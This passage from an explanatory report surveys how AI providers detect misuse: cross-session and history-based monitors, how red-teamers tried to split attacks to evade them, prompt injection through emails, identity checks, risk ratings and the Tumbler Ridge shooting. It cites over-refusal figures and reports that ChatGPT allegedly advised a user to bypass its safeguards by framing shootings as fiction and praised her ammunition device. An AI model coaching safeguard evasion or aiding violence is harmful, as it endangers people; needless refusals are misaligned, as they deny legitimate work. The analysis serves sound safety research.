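5. If the total passes a threshold, or the new request looks fairly suspicious by itself, a language model reads the evidence from the cluster and decides whether to refuse the request.

Suppose an ordinary filter refuses any request that scores above 0.8. Five requests from five accounts, each scoring 0.5, would all get through. Their scores add up to 2.5, which would trigger a review if the cluster's threshold were 2. The reviewing model has instructions to treat the same offensive steps in several sessions as strong evidence of misuse, and repetition within one session as weaker evidence.

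The monitor is fast because it compares each request with a limited number of cluster averages instead of every earlier conversation. Few requests reach the final review, and about 99% of all requests take hardly any longer than they would with an ordinary monitor.

### Results in simulated traffic

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues had AI agents attempt exercises from security contests, and split each attack across separate conversations. They hid these among ordinary coding and web tasks, for example 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it. For comparison, they ran a standard monitor that used the same language model but had access to only one conversation at a time.

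With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the standard monitor caught 55%, both at a false positive rate of 1.47%. To catch about 85% of attacks, the stateful monitor needed a false positive rate of 4.30% and the standard monitor needed 9.01%. The table converts these rates into numbers of conversations.

| Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused, per million |
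|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55% | 14,700 |
| Stateful | 65.8% | 14,700 |
| Standard | about 85% | 90,100 |
| Stateful | about 85% | 43,000 |

At the higher level of recall, the stateful monitor would avoid about 47,000 wrong refusals per million harmless conversations. It also caught attacks about 30% earlier. But it would still wrongly refuse 43,000 per million, or 4.30%, which is a lot. Among 27,200 harmless conversations, that rate means about 1,170 wrong refusals. Even if the monitor had also refused all 272 harmful conversations, fewer than one in five of its refusals would have been correct.

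The stateful monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. It caught 87.2% of attacks with a 3.09% false positive rate when there were ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, but 85% with a 4.30% false positive rate when there were a hundred. The amount of traffic doesn't affect a standard monitor's error rates, because it evaluates each conversation separately.

The likely reason is that clusters fill up with harmless requests that resemble the attack. Suppose one harmless conversation in 1,000 lands in the same cluster as an attack and looks mildly suspicious. There would be about three such conversations among 2,720 harmless ones, but about 27 among 27,200. Such conversations can push a cluster over the threshold when no attack is under way, or crowd a real attack out of the few examples that the reviewing model reads. An operator who raises the threshold to reduce false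 alarms will miss more attacks.

Six testers who could see the monitor's inner workings then spent two months trying to get past it. Early versions sometimes split an attack between neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and kept ambiguous requests in memory for so long that they caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to check several related clusters and rank the evidence. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks more often as related attempts built up across sessions, because the testers reused variants of the same wording even when they switched accounts. The researchers say a determined attacker can still hide evidence from the monitor and complete part of a task.

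### When strangers' requests count against a user

This kind of monitor can refuse someone's request partly because of what other users have typed. If 30 students on a security course did the same exercise in the same week, their requests would probably land in one cluster, and the reviewing model might mistake the same offensive steps in 30 separate sessions for a coordinated attack. The model is instructed not to refuse just because someone mentions a security contest or a reward for finding flaws, and its instructions include a warning that the test's strict policy can block legitimate defensive work. But most of the harmless traffic in the test was ordinary coding and web tasks, so the published false positive rates are a poor guide to how often students and security professionals would have legitimate requests refused.

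Judging a user by other people's activity is harder to justify here than on a social platform, where people at least choose whom to follow. The students in other sessions may be in another country, and nobody can avoid resembling people they have never met. As on a social platform, a decision based on other people's activity is also hard to appeal. Those people lose some privacy too, because the monitor uses their requests as evidence about a stranger.

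The harm is fairly small if the monitor only refuses one request. It would be much larger if the provider also used the cluster to raise each member's account risk rating.

### Tracking what a user has obtained

Another approach is to join only the sessions that belong to one user. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, describe a detector that keeps track of what an AI system has produced for a user, without trying to guess the user's intent. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads the system's outputs, but not the user's messages, and marks which components they contain. If $v_j$ is the list of marks for session $j$, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, the user's inventory after $n$ sessions is

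$$V=v_1\lor v_2\lor\dots\lor v_n,$$

where $\lor$ means that a component counts if it appears in at least one session. For example, take an attack with five components and a user whose sessions produced $(1,0,0,0,0)$, $(0,0,1,0,0)$ and $(1,0,0,0,0)$. The inventory is $(1,0,1,0,0)$, or two components out of five. Magnet flags the user once the inventory covers a large enough share of any attack on the list, and the operator decides how large that share must be.

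Isak and Dressman argue that a user can easily claim a good purpose but cannot so easily hide what the system produced. The same reasoning led OpenAI to judge answers by the harm they could do, but Magnet applies it to a whole history. Dual-use requests remain a problem, because an honest security tester may collect the same components as a criminal.

The researchers tested Magnet on 336 cases that covered two kinds of harm, phishing and incendiary devices. The harmless cases came from public ChatGPT conversations and failed attempts to produce something harmful. The researchers compared Magnet with a detector that judged each session separately and with one that selected the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history. The numbers in the last column assume an even split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases, which fits the reported percentages.

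| Detector | Recall | Precision | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 3 of 168 |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 7 of 168 |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% | 6 of 168 |

Most of the improvement came from using the user's history at all. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the detector that used 20 messages, which could easily be chance. When the researchers filled the histories with repeated messages, Magnet's recall fell less, from 73% to 66%, while the other detector's fell from 59% to 43%.

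Six false alarms in 168 is about 3.6%, or 36,000 per million harmless users, though the true rate could well be half or double that. The rate would also rise over time, because Magnet never removes a component from an inventory. Suppose each of an attack's five components independently has a 0.1% chance of appearing in any harmless session, and Magnet flags a user who has three. Magnet would then flag about 0.7% of harmless users within 100 sessions and about 74% within 1,000. Isak and Dressman found that adding harmless sessions to attackers' histories made little difference to Magnet's accuracy, but they did not test very long harmless histories. Deleting old components would reduce these false alarms, but would also help an attacker who is willing to wait.

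### Context within a single conversation

A provider can also learn a lot by reading one conversation from the beginning, which intrudes less on privacy than linking sessions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests this on about 6,200 synthetic conversations between a user, an AI agent and the agent's tools. In some, the user spreads a harmful job over several requests. In others, the user is innocent, but an email or web page that the agent reads contains a malicious instruction (prompt injection).

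A monitor that read only the current message caught 78.4% of the jobs that users had spread out, while one that read the whole conversation so far caught 95.6%. The AUC was 0.904 for the first monitor and 0.960 for the second. But the researchers allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, or 100,000 per million, so we can't compare these recall figures directly with those of Brown and colleagues.

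Pramod and colleagues also measured how often the first alarm came at a useful moment, between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. This happened in 16.6% of attacks for the monitor that read the whole conversation and 33.4% for the one that read only the current message. The best result, 49.5%, came from a monitor in which one model quoted the relevant parts of the conversation and another scored the quotations. Most of the badly timed alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early alarm does stop the attack, but an honest user might have taken the same steps.

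With most of the models tested, monitors that focused on the agent's actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused the first harmful step. The researchers count these as false positives because no harm followed. A provider that rates accounts might reasonably disagree, since even a failed attempt is evidence about the user.

Prompt injection makes it risky to count every alarm against the account holder. On these attacks, a monitor that looked for harmful intent in the tasks did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.521, while one that judged the agent's actions reached 0.985. The second monitor would therefore raise many correct alarms on the accounts of victims. Before a provider limits or bans an account, it needs to find out whether the harmful instruction came from the user.

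### Clio and the view of the whole service

Anthropic also looks for misuse after the fact by grouping large numbers of conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's main tool for this, also called Clio and since renamed Anthropic Insights. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then turns the summaries into embeddings, groups similar ones, and discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again without private details, and another model removes any cluster whose description still contains some. Analysts see only the descriptions and statistics. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

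Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information remained after each stage in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They counted as private anything that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. About 10% of the original conversations contained such information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. The language model that did the checking was right 98% of the time on a separate set of 1,237 examples, so it could have missed an occasional leak.

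Outside tests have had mixed results. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks with published clusters and could not identify any user. The team linked one cluster to a popular piece of open-source software, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic conversations they targeted in a local copy of Clio. They argue that Anthropic's audit does not rule out such an attack.

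These protections apply when Anthropic uses Clio for research, where it tells users that its employees have no access to raw conversations. When it uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. The leakage figures therefore don't measure privacy for people whose conversations end up in a safety investigation. If research clusters reveal rule-breaking, Anthropic also passes them to its safety team, but only in aggregate form.

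Anthropic has used Clio to find abuse that no single conversation revealed. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was allowed, but staff investigated and found that the accounts were working together to produce spam. In another, many accounts used the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play. In a third, several accounts were reselling access to Claude. After staff review, Anthropic removed the accounts in all three cases.

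Clio can also improve text filters without rating individual users. Tamkin and colleagues compared its clusters with the filters' decisions and found that the filters often flagged harmless requests about CVs, security-related programming, and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures. Correcting these errors keeps the people who made such requests from coming under suspicion, and doesn't require a record of who they are.

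Anthropic's investigators combine Clio with hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes several operations that these two methods and Anthropic's filters helped to find. One operation ran more than 100 fake social media accounts for paying clients. In another case, a user was building tools to collect leaked passwords for security cameras. Anthropic notes that some of this user's techniques also have legitimate uses, and that it had to consider the full context of the activity. In a third case, fraudsters posing as recruiters asked Claude to make their clumsy English sound natural, a request that many honest recruiters might also make.

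Clio has two weaknesses as a way to find attackers. It works by finding patterns across many conversations, so Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse. It also describes the people in a cluster roughly and sometimes harshly. About 3% of conversations don't clearly belong in their assigned cluster, which would be 30 people in a cluster of 1,000 conversations, each from a different person. According to the 2026 appendix, cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", for example by calling ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic is therefore right not to ban accounts automatically on the basis of a cluster.

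### Real traffic, rare attacks and shared accounts

Clio has run on real traffic, but Anthropic has not published its recall or precision in finding misuse. The other three studies report these figures only for artificial mixtures. One language model wrote nearly everything in the conversations that Pramod and colleagues used, including the tools' replies. Magnet's harmless cases came partly from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Outside researchers used WildChat to prepare their studies of Claude, and Anthropic found that some of their questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. A detector tuned on WildChat could likewise give misleading results on real traffic.

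Attacks are probably also much rarer than in any of these tests. If one conversation in 10,000 were part of an attack, a million conversations would include 100 harmful ones. At a false positive rate of 4.30%, the stateful monitor would wrongly refuse about 43,000 conversations. Even if it also refused all 100 harmful ones, only about one refusal in 430 would be correct. Its recall might well be lower, since it does worse as harmless traffic grows. Its false positive rate is 86 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's weapons filter flags. Instead of refusing requests, a provider could use the monitor to choose cases for staff to review or to place stricter limits on risky accounts, but 43,000 cases per million conversations would be far too many to review carefully.

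None of the three tests covers shared accounts. Twenty colleagues with one login would reach 1,000 sessions after 50 each. In the example above, Magnet would then have a 74% chance of flagging them for an attack that none of them was planning. A reseller's account could combine the sessions of hundreds of strangers. A hijacked account has the opposite problem, because its owner's long, harmless history may make the intruder look trustworthy, as it does in email.

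An attacker with several accounts can also escape a detector that follows only one. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment details, devices or internet addresses, which are harder to change than a user name. But a university's students may share an internet address and a family may share a payment card, so these links can connect innocent people to someone else's activity. A provider needs to know more about who is typing to tell one attacker with ten accounts from ten people who share a network, and it would have to collect that information from harmless users too.

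## Knowing who is asking: stated, inferred and verified identity

The easiest way for a provider to learn who is making a request is to let users say so, but users can easily lie. A provider can instead infer things about users from their past behaviour, which an attacker would need time to imitate, or check a passport or a company's registration, which an attacker would have to steal or forge. Evidence that is harder to fake generally requires the provider to know more about everyone who supplies it.

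### What people say about themselves

True information about the setting of a request changes how people judge it. In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) showed people harmful-looking queries with descriptions of the setting based on contextual integrity. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, each of the 450 queries had one safe and one unsafe setting, and about 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations. The setting had a statistically significant effect on their judgements (p < 0.0001), but the p-value doesn't measure how large the effect was.

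Seven language models, most of them from 2024, matched the majority human judgment on 78% to 89% of the combinations. Sun and colleagues found that commercial models in particular tended to differ from people on the safe settings, where they were too cautious even when the description made clear that an answer would do no harm.

The people in this study had no reason to doubt the descriptions, whereas an AI provider sees only what the user types. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) used 398 queries of the same kind to test what happens when an honest user explains their purpose. In one example, someone asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media and then says it is for a marketing course. The researchers listed the harmless facts each user needed, about 18 per query, and counted how many each model supplied. Without an explanation, 14 models supplied between 10.5%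 and 37.6% of these facts. When the first message included the purpose, they supplied between 25.1% and 72.1%.

For GPT-5.4, the share rose from 31.4% to 63.2%, while its average harm score rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 on a five-point scale. Harm scores rose more in longer conversations, to 2.7 for GPT-5.4 when the user explained the purpose along the way. Part of that increase comes from the scoring method, because the researchers scored each conversation by its worst answer and longer conversations contain more answers.

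Every simulated user in the study was honest, so it shows how much honest users gain when a model believes them, but not how much a liar would gain from the same sentence. Other work suggests that models respond to unsupported claims. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) added a line such as "I am a nurse" to professional questions, and found that claiming a relevant job raised the model's internal measure of the user's expertise for nearly every profession. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that an assistant with a memory can mistake a harmful request for a legitimate one because of personal details it has stored. An attacker could therefore make a false claim in one session and benefit from it in another.

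A claimed profession is weak evidence because more people will lie about theirs if the claim is rewarded. Suppose 30% of honest security professionals mention their job, and 5% of intruders falsely claim the same job. The claim then multiplies the odds that the user is honest by six. If the provider starts giving fuller answers to people who make the claim, every intruder has a reason to make it, and doing so takes one sentence. If they all do, and honest professionals still mention their job 30% of the time, the claim multiplies the odds of honesty by 0.3, which makes it a slight sign of an attack. The hackers who used Claude Code in 2025 falsely told it that they worked for security firms.

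Users' claims about themselves are more believable when they gain nothing by them, or when the claims call for a more cautious answer. In *Safe for Whom?* (2026), Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues studied advice on health and money, where a bad answer mainly harms the person who asked. In one of their examples, a user asks how to get in shape for a big event. Ordinary diet advice suits a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

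The researchers had healthcare and finance professionals invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. An AI model then rated the same answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for safety, with and without the client's details. On a seven-point scale, GPT-5's health advice scored 5.1 without the details and, with them, 5.4 for clients with low vulnerability, 4.5 for medium and 3.0 for high.

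People could try to close this gap by describing themselves. When the researchers added up to five personal facts to the question, answers for the most vulnerable clients improved from about 3 to almost 4, but a gap of about one point remained between ratings made with and without the full profile. Choosing different facts would probably not have helped much, because people said they would share nearly the same facts that the professionals considered most relevant. The exact scores are uncertain, since nobody checked the AI model's ratings against experts' judgements.

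A provider could use earlier conversations to fill in what a user leaves out of a request. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) tests this on real users' chats by collecting everything a person has revealed about their illnesses, state of mind, family and finances, then judging each later answer against that profile. Such a profile might protect a person recovering from anorexia, but it is also a file of medical and financial information that the person never chose to create.

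### Account risk ratings

An account risk rating relies on what users have done, so a user cannot improve it just by writing one sentence. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first model OpenAI rates as "Critical" for hacking ability, meaning it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained the model with two sets of limits. The stricter set rules out most of the dual-use help with hacking that the standard set allows. OpenAI applies the stricter set to accounts it assesses as higher risk and gives its monitoring systems more context on those accounts. A related safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations when a user may be planning violence.

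Two sets of limits let OpenAI be strict with a few accounts without refusing the same requests from everyone. A wrong rating does little harm to most people, who never ask for an exploit, but it could stop a penetration tester, who breaks into clients' systems with permission, from using the model for much of their work. The mistake may also be hard to undo. A monitor that checks more of an account's activity will find more that seems suspicious, and if those findings feed into the rating, the account could stay rated as risky even though its owner's behaviour has not changed.

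OpenAI has disclosed little about how it makes these ratings. Its guidance for developers, *Cybersecurity checks*, refers to "signals of potentially suspicious cybersecurity activity" and to thresholds, but specifies neither. OpenAI does not appear to have published a false positive rate for the ratings. It expects its checks to affect only a small portion of traffic, but its *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that they may slow or stop legitimate work, including work that is not directly related to security. The system card reports a score of 0.977 out of 1 for safe answers in biology under the stricter limits. That score measures how the model behaves once the limits are on, not whether OpenAI turned them on for the right people.

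The rules on notice and appeal are clearer for users who lose access. A developer whose traffic crosses a threshold gets an error code that identifies the cause, and can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends. If the developer runs an app for many people and gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each of them, OpenAI can suspend one person after human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation. The identifiers need not contain names, so they can keep one user's misconduct from affecting the others with fairly little loss of privacy, though they also let OpenAI build a history for each person.

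None of this clearly covers someone whose account has only moved to the stricter limits. Such a user would see more refusals, but might reasonably blame the model and not realize there is a decision to appeal.

### Guessing a user's age

Age prediction infers a fact that many people have a reason to lie about. A user who claims to be 15 is probably telling the truth, because the claim brings more restrictions, but a 15-year-old may claim to be 35 to avoid them. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI says the system uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and how its use changes over time. If the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT treats the user as under 18.

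Being classed as under 18 has broader consequences than a hacking rating. OpenAI trained Astra not to take part in romantic role-play with anyone "known or predicted to be under 18", and to follow stricter rules for them on sexual content, eating disorders, dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods.

Suppose that 10% of a million users are under 18, and that a system detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of adults. It would restrict 90,000 children and 45,000 adults, and treat 10,000 children as adults. A system that treats users as children when it is unsure of their age will wrongly restrict many adults. Those mistakes may fall mostly on particular groups, such as teachers who ask about homework or adults who have gone back to school.

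Adults whom OpenAI wrongly flags as minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document through an outside company. In the example, 45,000 adults would have to do this or accept a restricted service. Guessing ages spares most adults an identity check, but some still face one only because they behave like someone younger.

### Verified access for security work

Identity checks can also unlock abilities that a provider withholds from ordinary users. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI believed the model had crossed a new threshold of cybersecurity risk. The program began with automated identity checks and later added further tiers for people willing to prove that they defend computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

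The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the closest equivalent, replaced its single level of access with three tiers in October 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | What the company checks or requires | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a paid plan and a hardware security key | Malware analysis, finding flaws, testing fixes |
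| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Photo ID for individuals, business records for organisations, a description of the work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | The above, plus background checks and evidence of skilled or accredited testers | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
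| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks |

OpenAI's identity check for individuals includes a government document and a "know your customer" check like those banks carry out, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic may ask for a live selfie as well as the document.

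These checks establish who the users are and, in the higher tiers, whether they do security work for a living, but not whether a particular target has agreed to a test. Anthropic requires in-house red teams, which attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI requires Daybreak users to stay within systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. Both providers mostly rely on the user's word about the target. A verified user's word is more credible than an anonymous user's, because a verified person or firm has a reputation and a business to lose.

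Defenders gain a lot when access works. In OpenAI's own tests, Daybreak Blue raised the completion rate for finding, analysing and patching flaws to 100% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. But in practice, Blue users still get the standard safeguards on Astra, and only Red organisations get fewer refusals. OpenAI plans to reduce refusals for Blue users too, and has acknowledged that the limits on Astra will prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

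### People who cannot pass the checks

The requirements exclude many honest people. A 17-year-old who enters hacking contests is too young for Daybreak. Independent researchers cannot apply for the higher tiers at either company, even though many of them find serious flaws for a living. A subscription and a hardware key take up much more of a student's income in a poor country than an engineer's in California. OpenAI also does not offer Daybreak in every region.

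Small companies face a similar problem with Anthropic's evidence rules. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access through a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws, or through a government accreditation such as Britain's CHECK or America's FedRAMP. A small firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted report. A new firm in Nairobi could do excellent work and still not have all of these. Its clients would then have weaker protection against attackers who avoid the paperwork by using stolen accounts or models with downloadable weights.

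Anthropic is more forgiving of failed applications than OpenAI. Its applicants can try again after seven days with better evidence, and those who qualify only for a lower tier receive that tier. At OpenAI, if an individual's account remains ineligible after verification, support staff cannot override the decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed access from some individual Blue users because of a technical fault in its verification process, then apologised and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

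Excluding someone matters less when defenders rarely need the locked abilities. Both companies let ordinary users review code and fix known flaws, which covers much everyday security work. A system with several levels of access would exclude fewer people than a single gate. For example, it could let a student attack deliberately vulnerable practice machines that the provider runs. The provider would then know the target was legitimate and would not need the student's passport.

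### Stolen accounts and leaked documents

Verification makes an account more valuable to a thief, because anyone who takes over a verified tester's account gets both its wider permissions and the tester's good reputation. OpenAI includes "compromised trusted identities" among the threats it plans for.

This is why individual Daybreak users need a hardware key, a small device holding a secret that cannot be copied off it. The key responds only to login requests from the genuine site, so a fake login page gets nothing a thief can reuse. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace the keys their software uses at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will ban long-lived keys and require a phishing-resistant login method. These measures don't help if malware controls a computer on which the owner has already logged in, or if the owner rents out the account, so providers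 still have to monitor verified users. Anthropic requires most participants to accept data retention for this purpose, so defenders who want fewer refusals usually give up some privacy both at the identity check and in their daily work.

Attackers also target the documents. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers had broken into a customer service supplier and may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The supplier had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages, so some of the people affected had sent a passport or driving licence only to correct a decision about them. Such a leak is harder to remedy than a leaked password because users can't change their date of birth or face.

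A provider can reduce this risk by deleting documents as soon as it has checked them, or by having a specialist company check them. But these companies hold documents for many clients, so a breach at one can affect people who have never heard of it. The Discord leak also shows that if staff handle appeals outside the main verification system, the system they use needs protection too.

### Proving a fact without giving a name

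Anonymous credentials could let an AI provider verify a fact it needs about a user without learning who the user is. An issuer, such as a professional body, checks a person's documents once and puts a signed credential on their phone. The phone can later prove to the provider that its owner is an adult or a certified tester, without revealing a name or anything else that would link one visit to the next. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

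Privacy Pass, which became an internet standard in 2024, is one of the simplest designs. It was originally a way to let people who had solved one puzzle to prove they were human skip the next. It uses points on an elliptic curve, which a computer can easily multiply by a number, although nobody can feasibly work out that number from the result. One version works as follows:

1. The user's device picks a random serial number $t$ and turns it into a point $P=H(t)$ with a public function $H$.
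2. The device picks another random number $r$ and sends the issuer only the disguised point $rP$.
3. The issuer checks that the user qualifies, multiplies the point by its secret key $k$, and returns $krP$. It also proves that it used the same key as for everyone else, since it could otherwise mark people by giving each of them a different key.
4. The device divides out $r$, which leaves the token $kP$.
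5. On a later visit, the device presents $t$ and proof that it holds $kP$. The issuer calculates $kH(t)$ for itself, checks that the two match, and records $t$ so that nobody can use the token again.

The issuer cannot match the token to the earlier request, because every disguised point it has signed would lead to this token for some value of $r$. All the requests are equally likely to be the source.

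A token of this kind shows that its holder was in good standing when the issuer signed it. If the holder then misuses the service, the provider can end the session but cannot cancel the holder's other tokens, because it does not know which ones they are.

Anonymous credit tokens, a design by Samuel Schlesinger and Jonathan Katz, store a balance that an AI provider could use as a deposit. Suppose a user starts with 100 credits, and each session requires 20. The user's device proves that the balance is at least 20, without revealing the total, and receives a new credential for the remaining credits. The provider returns the 20 credits at the end of the session unless it detects misuse. Someone who misused five sessions would run out of credits, but the provider would never learn that the same person was behind all five. However, the provider has to decide on the refund soon after the session,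 and investigators often discover misuse weeks later.

zk-promises, a design published by Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues in 2024, lets a provider penalize misuse it finds after a session. The user's device holds a record, such as a reputation score, and a public log holds a sealed version that the user cannot secretly alter. In each session the device gives the provider a one-time ticket. If the provider later finds misuse, it publishes the ticket with a penalty attached. Before the next session, the device must prove that it has looked for all of its tickets up to a recent date, applied any penalties, and still has a high enough score. A user who ignores a penalty cannot produce this proof, and the provider never learns whose score fell.

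The record could in principle hold more than a score, such as Magnet's inventory of the attack components a user has obtained. It could stay on the user's device, which would prove at each visit that the inventory was still below the limit. Nobody seems to have built this for an AI service. A monitor like Brown and colleagues', which groups similar requests from different accounts, could work on anonymous sessions without much change because it compares requests rather than users.

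### What anonymous credentials leave unsolved

If the detector makes a mistake, a tester may be penalized wrongly and have to admit that the session was theirs in order to contest the penalty, which gives up the anonymity that the system was meant to protect. Anonymity can also fail because a prompt contains the user's name or an employer's source code, or because the provider links sessions through an internet address or a payment card. Proving that one holds a certain certificate can also reveal a lot, since if only 12 people in a country hold it, the user must be one of them.

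Somebody still has to issue the credentials. If AI companies issue them, they still have to collect the same documents, although they can no longer link those documents to what each person asks. Governments already hold the documents, but a government that issues credentials can refuse them to dissidents, and hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity. Professional bodies know who is qualified, but they tend to recognise the same established testers who can already get into Daybreak. A provider that accepts many issuers excludes fewer people, but attackers will then go to the least careful issuer.

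The hardest problem is keeping each person to one credential. A ban means little to someone who can get another credential the next day, and a person with ten credentials can misuse the service ten times as much before losing them all. To prevent this, an issuer has to keep something unique about each person so that it can recognise anyone who has already enrolled. A passport number works for most people who have a passport, but people with two nationalities can have two passports. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises instead, and regulators in several countries have restricted it over the collection of biometric data. An issuer can store the number or the scan in scrambled form, and can split it between organisations so that none of them can read it alone. Even then, the issuer cannot stop someone from enrolling honestly and then selling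 the phone that holds the credential.

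## Conversations about violence and reports to the police

If an AI provider suspects a user of planning a break-in, it can refuse the request or close the account. If the user seems to be planning to hurt someone, the provider can also tell the police, who may send armed officers to the user's home. A mistaken report can do far more harm than a mistaken refusal, but people can die if the provider fails to report a real threat. In 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to report a user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

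### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The attack also injured 27 people, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

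OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the account, and staff reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to contact the police. They banned the account but did not report her to the police, because they did not see "credible and imminent planning".

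British Columbia alleges that members of OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the police, and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. The claim comes from whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police.

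Requiring a danger to be imminent makes sense in an emergency, but people can plan an attack for months. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. She said OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria. That judgment is easier to make now that the account's user has killed eight people. O'Leary did not estimate how many harmless users OpenAI would report to the police under the same criteria, which is harder to judge.

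The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT either. She opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, even though it had a system for catching banned users who return. The second account may have contained identifying details that the system failed to match, but O'Leary did not explain how OpenAI found it. When a provider bans someone without telling anyone else and then fails to recognise them on their return, it can't connect their new conversations to the history that made them look dangerous.

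Nobody can know whether a police visit in the summer of 2025 would have prevented the attack. Officers might have found a weapon, or just a teenager who said she was writing a story. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The magazine also reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and suggested improvements.

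Survivors, witnesses and families are suing OpenAI and Altman in California. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims. British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September 2026, seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the victims' suits and argues that any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

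On 3 December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that Van Rootselaar's conversations be released on 8 December, except those about making weapons and explosives. She wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had described herself as a minor with mental health problems. The suits therefore concern what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar as well as OpenAI's silence. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating, and OpenAI is challenging in court an order to produce documents, according to the Brandon Sun's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

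### From an automated flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the route a case now takes:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag an account or conversation.
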